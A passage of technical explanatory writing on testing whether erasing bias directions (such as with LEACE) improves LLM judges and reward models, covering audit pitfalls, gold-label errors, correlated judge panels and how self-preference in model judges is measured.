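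The engineer should choose hard comparisons without using the evaluator's own verdicts, for example by how often other models solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues report bias sensitivity only for verdicts that the evaluator originally got right. The same selection would distort a test of accuracy, because the unedited evaluator would score 100% and the edited one could not do better.

Hard comparisons also need their own margin, because if they make up a tenth of the test, a 10-point loss on them lowers overall accuracy by only one point. LLMBar, a benchmark that Soumik used, is a suitable source. It pairs a clearly better answer with one that has superficially attractive features.

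The engineer can check calibration by comparing the judge's confidence with its accuracy separately for each cue group. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* describes bias as miscalibration in an identifiable group. A judge that favours its own model family, for instance, is overconfident when it chooses that family's answers.

Erasure often shrinks the gaps between a reward model's scores, so the engineer should first use separate data to refit the formula that converts a gap into a probability. If this restores calibration in every group, the edit probably changed only the scale of the scores. If the model is still overconfident in some groups, rescaling isn't enough to repair it.

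### Audits that pass by construction

Engineers often check an erasure by training a new linear probe and confirming that it can't detect the cue. LEACE always passes this check on the data used to fit it, because it makes the group averages equal. The best linear probe then gives every text the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

When He and colleagues trained and tested a linear probe on the fitting data, it scored exactly 0.5 for every pair of attributes, every data split and every image model. On photographs of people who weren't in the fitting data, a linear probe averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the model. A small neural network averaged 0.86 to 0.90, so most of the information was still there in nonlinear form.

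The linear probe does better on new data because the eraser relies on averages and covariances estimated from a limited sample. Work by He and colleagues shows that, after whitening, the remaining squared difference between the two groups' averages grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples.

When an engineer applies LEACE just before a reward model's linear readout, long and short answers in the fitting data get the same average score by construction. Finding no gap between those averages therefore shows only that the code works.

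An audit can also mislead by comparing the probe's score with how well quality alone predicts the cue. In the chest X-ray study, the diagnosis alone predicted a chest tube with an AUROC of 0.89. After LEACE, attackers that saw only the edited vectors scored lower, at 0.80, but they still reached 0.77 among patients with the same diagnosis. The vectors therefore still held information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, which the first comparison missed. An engineer should likewise probe for length separately among good answers and among bad ones.

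He et al. fitted the eraser on one set of patients, trained the attackers on a second and tested them on a third. For a grader, all the answers to one question should stay in the same set, or the test will contain near-copies of the fitting data. The engineer should also choose the strength of the edit before looking at the test set. Fein et al. fitted the directions on 500 MMLU questions and tested on a separate 13,542.

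### Where gold labels come from

Checkable tasks, such as maths problems and code with tests, give the most independent labels. These labels usually cover only the final result, so they can fail to show that the evaluator has become worse at judging explanations. Engineers can also insert an error into a good answer to create a pair in which the better answer is known. For most open-ended questions, people or other models have to supply the labels.

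People may prefer longer answers even when they are no better. Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 pairs the two answers are equally good, and people choose the longer one 60% of the time. An evaluator that always prefers the longer answer will agree with people on 60% of these pairs, while one that ignores length will agree on about 50%. Removing the bias would then appear to lower overall accuracy by 3 points, even if no verdict on the other 700 pairs changed.

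Models may have stronger biases than people. In a small check by Soumik, two people compared 30 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. On average, they preferred the version with headings, bold text and similar markup 57% of the time. Four of the five model judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Using those judges' labels would reward a preference that people share only weakly, if at all.

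Using a panel of models helps less than its size suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which gives the panel the value of

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

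independent votes. With the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7.

Using different kinds of judges doesn't solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and typed decision models make correlated errors. Polling one model repeatedly also helps little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking the majority of five votes instead of one raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

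The test can reject a successful edit if the panel that supplies the gold labels shares the bias the engineer is trying to remove. For example, the judges that Lukassen and colleagues (2026) tested mark down padded answers. If those judges supplied the gold labels, removing the same bias from a reward model would seem to turn correct verdicts into wrong ones.

Even unbiased labelling errors are concentrated among a judge's apparent mistakes, where they do the most harm. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate, the gold labels are 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 two-way comparisons, the judge and the labels will disagree on 260. The judge will be wrong in 180 of these and the label in 80. So although only 10% of the labels are wrong, label errors account for 31% of the judge's apparent mistakes.

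The problem was worse in the self-preference experiment. People agreed with the gold labels on 90.5% of the correct votes for the rival and 84.7% of the justified self-preferences, but on only 43.8% of the unjustified ones. Because there were only two summaries to choose from, this means people sided with Llama in 56% of the cases that the study counted as Llama's mistakes. If their choices were right, reversing nearly all of those verdicts would have done slightly more harm than good. But the human choices aren't certain either, since judging summaries is partly a matter of taste.

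An engineer can reduce this problem by carefully labelling only the comparisons where the verdict changed, because the others don't affect the difference in accuracy. In the example with 30 corrected and 45 broken verdicts, labelling those 75 comparisons would be enough to settle whether the edit helped on that sample. The labellers shouldn't know which version of the evaluator chose which answer.

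### Measuring self-preference

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's preferences with those of a panel of three models from other families to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. Its DBG score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer, minus the share in which the panel prefers the judge's answer. A positive score suggests self-preference.

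In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, which gives Qwen a score of −2.2 points. Qwen might seem to favour itself if it were compared only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

Chen and colleagues model the score as the average of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, δ is the difference in quality between the two answers, and b is the judge's bias towards its own. With b = 1, the score is 23 points when the answers are equally good but only 3 points when the judge's own answer is much better (δ = 3). The same bias can therefore give very different scores against different rivals.

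The researchers checked the panel against people on 100 comparisons. The panel preferred the stronger model's answer in 66% of cases and people preferred it in 63%, but the panel and people agreed on only 74% of individual comparisons (Cohen's kappa of about 0.43). The panel may be adequate for estimating the average bias, but its labels are too unreliable to identify which individual verdicts an edit has made wrong.

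A high DBG score can also result from poor judgment rather than self-preference. The smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 41.7 points. A judge that chose by coin toss would get the same score if the panel preferred its answers 8.3% of the time.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. If the judge supports the replacement as much as it supported its own answer, authorship does not explain its mistake. They measured self-preference as the difference between these two levels of support and tested that difference with a paired t-test.

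On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 49.8% and the replacements 0.2 points more, which is about what random guessing would produce. Across 37,448 comparisons from reproductions of four earlier studies, poor judgment accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

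Some self-preference remained. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4%, 23.3 points more than it gave the replacements. The method matches answers only by whether they lose to the same reference, so one may still be more persuasive. But the results hardly changed when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

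The cause of a judge's mistakes affects which remedy could work. If a judge appears to favor its own answers mostly because the questions are difficult, a direction fitted to those verdicts may mainly capture its uncertainty. An engineer can test for this by erasing the direction and having the judge compare two other models' answers. If the edit removes only self-preference, the judge's verdicts on these answers should barely change.
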